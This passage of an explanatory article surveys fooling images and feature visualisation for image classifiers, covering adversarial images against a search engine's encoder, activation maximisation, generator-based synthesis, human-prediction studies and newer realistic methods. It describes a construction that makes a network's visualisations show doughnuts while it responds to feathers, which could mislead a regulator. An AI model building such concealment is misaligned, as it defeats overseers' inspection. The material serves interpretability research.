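The search engine is probably the most realistic target, because the attacker can upload exact pixels. Gupta and colleagues argue that SPOOK's weak transfer between encoders does not remove this risk, since an attacker only needs to fool the search engine's encoder. The images are also quick to make. One graphics processor optimised images for 1,000 ImageNet captions in 2.36 hours, or about 8.5 seconds each. But each image took 50,000 queries, so the attacker would need a copy of the encoder or a service that returns that many similarity scores. JPEG compression also stopped most of the images from working.

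To defend against such images, Gupta and colleagues suggest comparing several encoders and checking whether an image-captioning program gives a consistent description. Comparing encoders is promising against existing SPOOK images because they transfer weakly between encoders, but an attacker could optimise an image against all the encoders at once.

Fooling a classifier through a camera is harder because the printed image has to work at different distances and angles and in different lighting. If the camera is in a moving car, the image also has to keep working from one frame to the next. Some patterns can survive being photographed, since CPPN images on a laptop screen fooled a phone app. A guard might still notice someone holding a sheet of static in front of a face scanner.

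### Gradient ascent and clearer images

Researchers who have a network's weights do not need evolution to find what raises its scores. They can use activation maximisation, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes as repeating the step

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $f$ is the output to be raised, which can be a class score or the activation of a unit deep inside the network, and $\eta$ is the step size.

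Nguyen and colleagues used this method to raise AlexNet's confidence to 99.99% for each of 20 example classes, and the images were mostly unrecognisable. They then added regularisation, extra rules that favour some kinds of image over others. One version multiplied the image's difference from the average ImageNet picture by 0.99 at every step. A detail that the gradient does not reinforce loses 63% of its contrast in 100 steps, so weakly reinforced details fade. The average confidence fell to 98.59%, and the images became more recognisable.

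Other versions also blurred the image a little after each step, which removes fine speckle. With a lower learning rate and the strongest blurring tried, many classes never reached 99%, but some of the images were clearer, so the clearest image of a class is not always the one with the highest score.

If a dog's face appears only after a program suppresses fine detail, the picture reflects both what the network responds to and the program's rules, which complicates its use as evidence about the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) says that hand-designed rules in general may introduce outside biases. Without such rules, however, the image is usually unrecognisable, and people can learn little from it.

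### Searching through an image generator

A generator can replace the hand-designed rules with what another network has learned about photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that two of the co-authors, Dosovitskiy and Brox, had trained to reconstruct photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet. The generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $y$, its code, into a picture. The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

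$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big(\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\|\big)$$

where $\Phi_h$ is the activation of the chosen unit in the network under study. The second term keeps the code small, with $\lambda$ set to 0.005. Like a CPPN, the generator limits the search to images it can draw, but these look much more like photographs. The results included convincing candles, lipsticks and table lamps.

Many of these pictures showed whole objects, so Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that the network had captured a great deal of global structure. They contrasted this with the hypothesis that three of them had proposed in 2014 from the repetition ablation.

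The structure could have come from the generator, though, so they tested this. They trained three networks, each on the 1,000 ImageNet classes plus an altered copy of each class, making 2,000 in all. To make the altered copies, they cut the pictures into quarters and rearranged them for one network, changed the colours for another, and blurred the pictures for the third. The same generator then produced cut-up, miscoloured or blurred objects for the altered classes, and often coherent, natural-looking ones for the normal classes.

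This shows that the generator does not force every picture to look normal. But the training required each network to distinguish normal pictures from altered ones. To tell an intact bird from a cut-up one, a network must learn something about how the parts are arranged, which an ordinary classifier may not need to do. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about whether ordinary CaffeNet learns global structure. A simple further test would be to cut up ordinary photographs in the same way and measure how far CaffeNet's logit for the correct class falls.

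Another of their experiments supports the idea that the variety in such images can reflect the training data. For some classes, such as school bus, the generated pictures seldom showed the whole object in a standard view. Only 2% of the training pictures of school buses showed that view, compared with 31% for table lamp and 49% for brambling, a bird that the generated pictures usually showed whole. When the researchers moved the standard views of five such classes into separate classes and trained a new network, the images generated for the new classes included entire buses with wheels and windows.

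They also generated 160-frame videos for a network that recognises human activities. The frames did not flow smoothly into one another, which suggested that the network ignored their order. They tested this directly by shuffling the frames of a real video, and the classification did not change substantially.

What the images show also depends on which score the search maximises. For similar classes, such as Indian and African elephants, the images that maximised the logit were almost indistinguishable. Preliminary attempts to maximise the softmax probability gave distinct patterns that were hard to interpret. A logit can rise with any feature of elephants, but the softmax probability rises with features that one elephant has and the other lacks. Fooling searches maximise softmax confidence, so a champion may show the features that distinguish a class from similar ones and omit many that its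 members share.

### Whether the pictures help people predict a network

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether activation maximisation helps people predict how a network responds to photographs. They used units from Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they took a photograph that activated it strongly and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part of the image. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

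Five groups of fifty people, recruited online, took part. Four groups first saw nine pictures that activated the unit: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in one important patch. The fifth group saw none.

| Pictures shown | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, mixed or blurred pictures | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

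Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The synthetic images helped, but no more than ordinary photographs did. Simple rules worked nearly as well without any pictures of what activates the unit. For example, always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so inattention cannot explain much of the result.

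The patches were all the same size and shape, so they could not isolate fine details, where synthetic images might have a greater advantage. The experiment also used regularised images of individual units, not evolved images of classes. Still, it is close to the test needed to check the baseball inference, and it gives little reason to expect evolved images to be more informative than a set of high-scoring photographs.

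### Whether a network processes the pictures as it does photographs

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked inside the network instead. If a synthetic image of a cat shows what a network looks for in cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. They compared activations in each layer of Inception-V1 and put the similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of one class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes:

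$$\frac{s_{\text{image, same class}} - s_{\text{different classes}}}{s_{\text{same class}} - s_{\text{different classes}}}$$

The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. They were about as similar to photographs of their own class as pictures of cats are to pictures of aeroplanes or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how networks process photographs. That may be slightly too strong, because an image that isolates one feature, such as a pair of ears, would activate few of the units that respond to a whole cat, even if ears matter in photographs. But the result shows that a high output score is poor evidence that the earlier layers process an image as they would a photograph. Researchers could run the same check on the 1,000 CPPN champions, which the early layers would probably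 also process differently from photographs.

They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. The designer adds a detector $E$ that returns 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and a new unit $A$ that works in effect like this:

$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}(F - k(1-E))$$

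If $k$ is large, say 100, the first term is 0 for every photograph, so $A$ equals $F$ and responds to feathers. For a synthetic image, the second term is 0 and $A$ equals $D$, so activation maximisation produces an image of a doughnut. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer reduced Inception-V1's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This could mislead a regulator who relied on visualisations to inspect a company's network.

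The theoretical argument by Geirhos and colleagues also applies to unaltered networks. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and someone knows exactly which images produce the two extremes. For a new photograph, one unit with those extremes could return 0.9 and another 0.1. Guessing 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, and they prove that no way of using the two extremes guarantees a smaller error. This holds even if the person knows the unit belongs to a trained neural network.

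The proof rules out a guarantee that visualisations are reliable, but they may still provide useful hints. It shows that a misleading network with the same extremes exists, but not that ordinary training tends to produce one. Conclusions from fooling images are limited in the same way, because the images show that certain errors are possible but not how often they occur. The small benefit to people in the occlusion experiment suggests that the hints have some practical value. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to generate hypotheses but not to confirm them.

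### More natural pictures

Recent work mostly tries to make the pictures easier to understand. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, note that current methods often produce unrecognisable images with repetitive patterns, as Nguyen and colleagues saw in 2014. The VITAL method optimises an image so that its internal features are distributed like those of real images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* objects to describing the images in a text prompt and giving the prompt to a diffusion model, because the description loses information. It proposes EnergyDPS, which is meant to avoid this loss.

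Making the pictures more realistic can hide a network's faults. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that a picture may have to differ from natural images to reveal a spurious feature, one that the network uses but shouldn't. For example, if a network labels anything with a certain background texture as a fish, a method that always draws convincing fish could hide the error. The same work reports that its pictures are closer to natural images in the network's internal features, but says this does not necessarily make them more helpful to people. It recommends using them alongside other methods.

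### When evolution is the better tool

Gradient ascent is usually the better way to study a network if the researcher has its weights. It is faster, and it can target hidden units as easily as classes. Evolution is useful when the weights are secret, or when some step between the image and the score has no usable gradient, such as saving to a file format that rounds pixel values, printing and photographing the image, or rendering a three-dimensional object. Evolution also makes it easy to impose a rule on the image, such as a limit of five altered pixels. With an archive, a single query is enough to compare each new image with the current best image for every class.

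The results are still only hypotheses about photographs, but testing them doesn't require the classifier's weights either. In the baseball test, the lead in logits equals $\ln(p_b/p_r)$, where $p_b$ is the confidence for baseball and $p_r$ is the highest confidence among the other classes. A researcher could therefore evolve the images and test the stitching on photographs using only the classifier's output probabilities.
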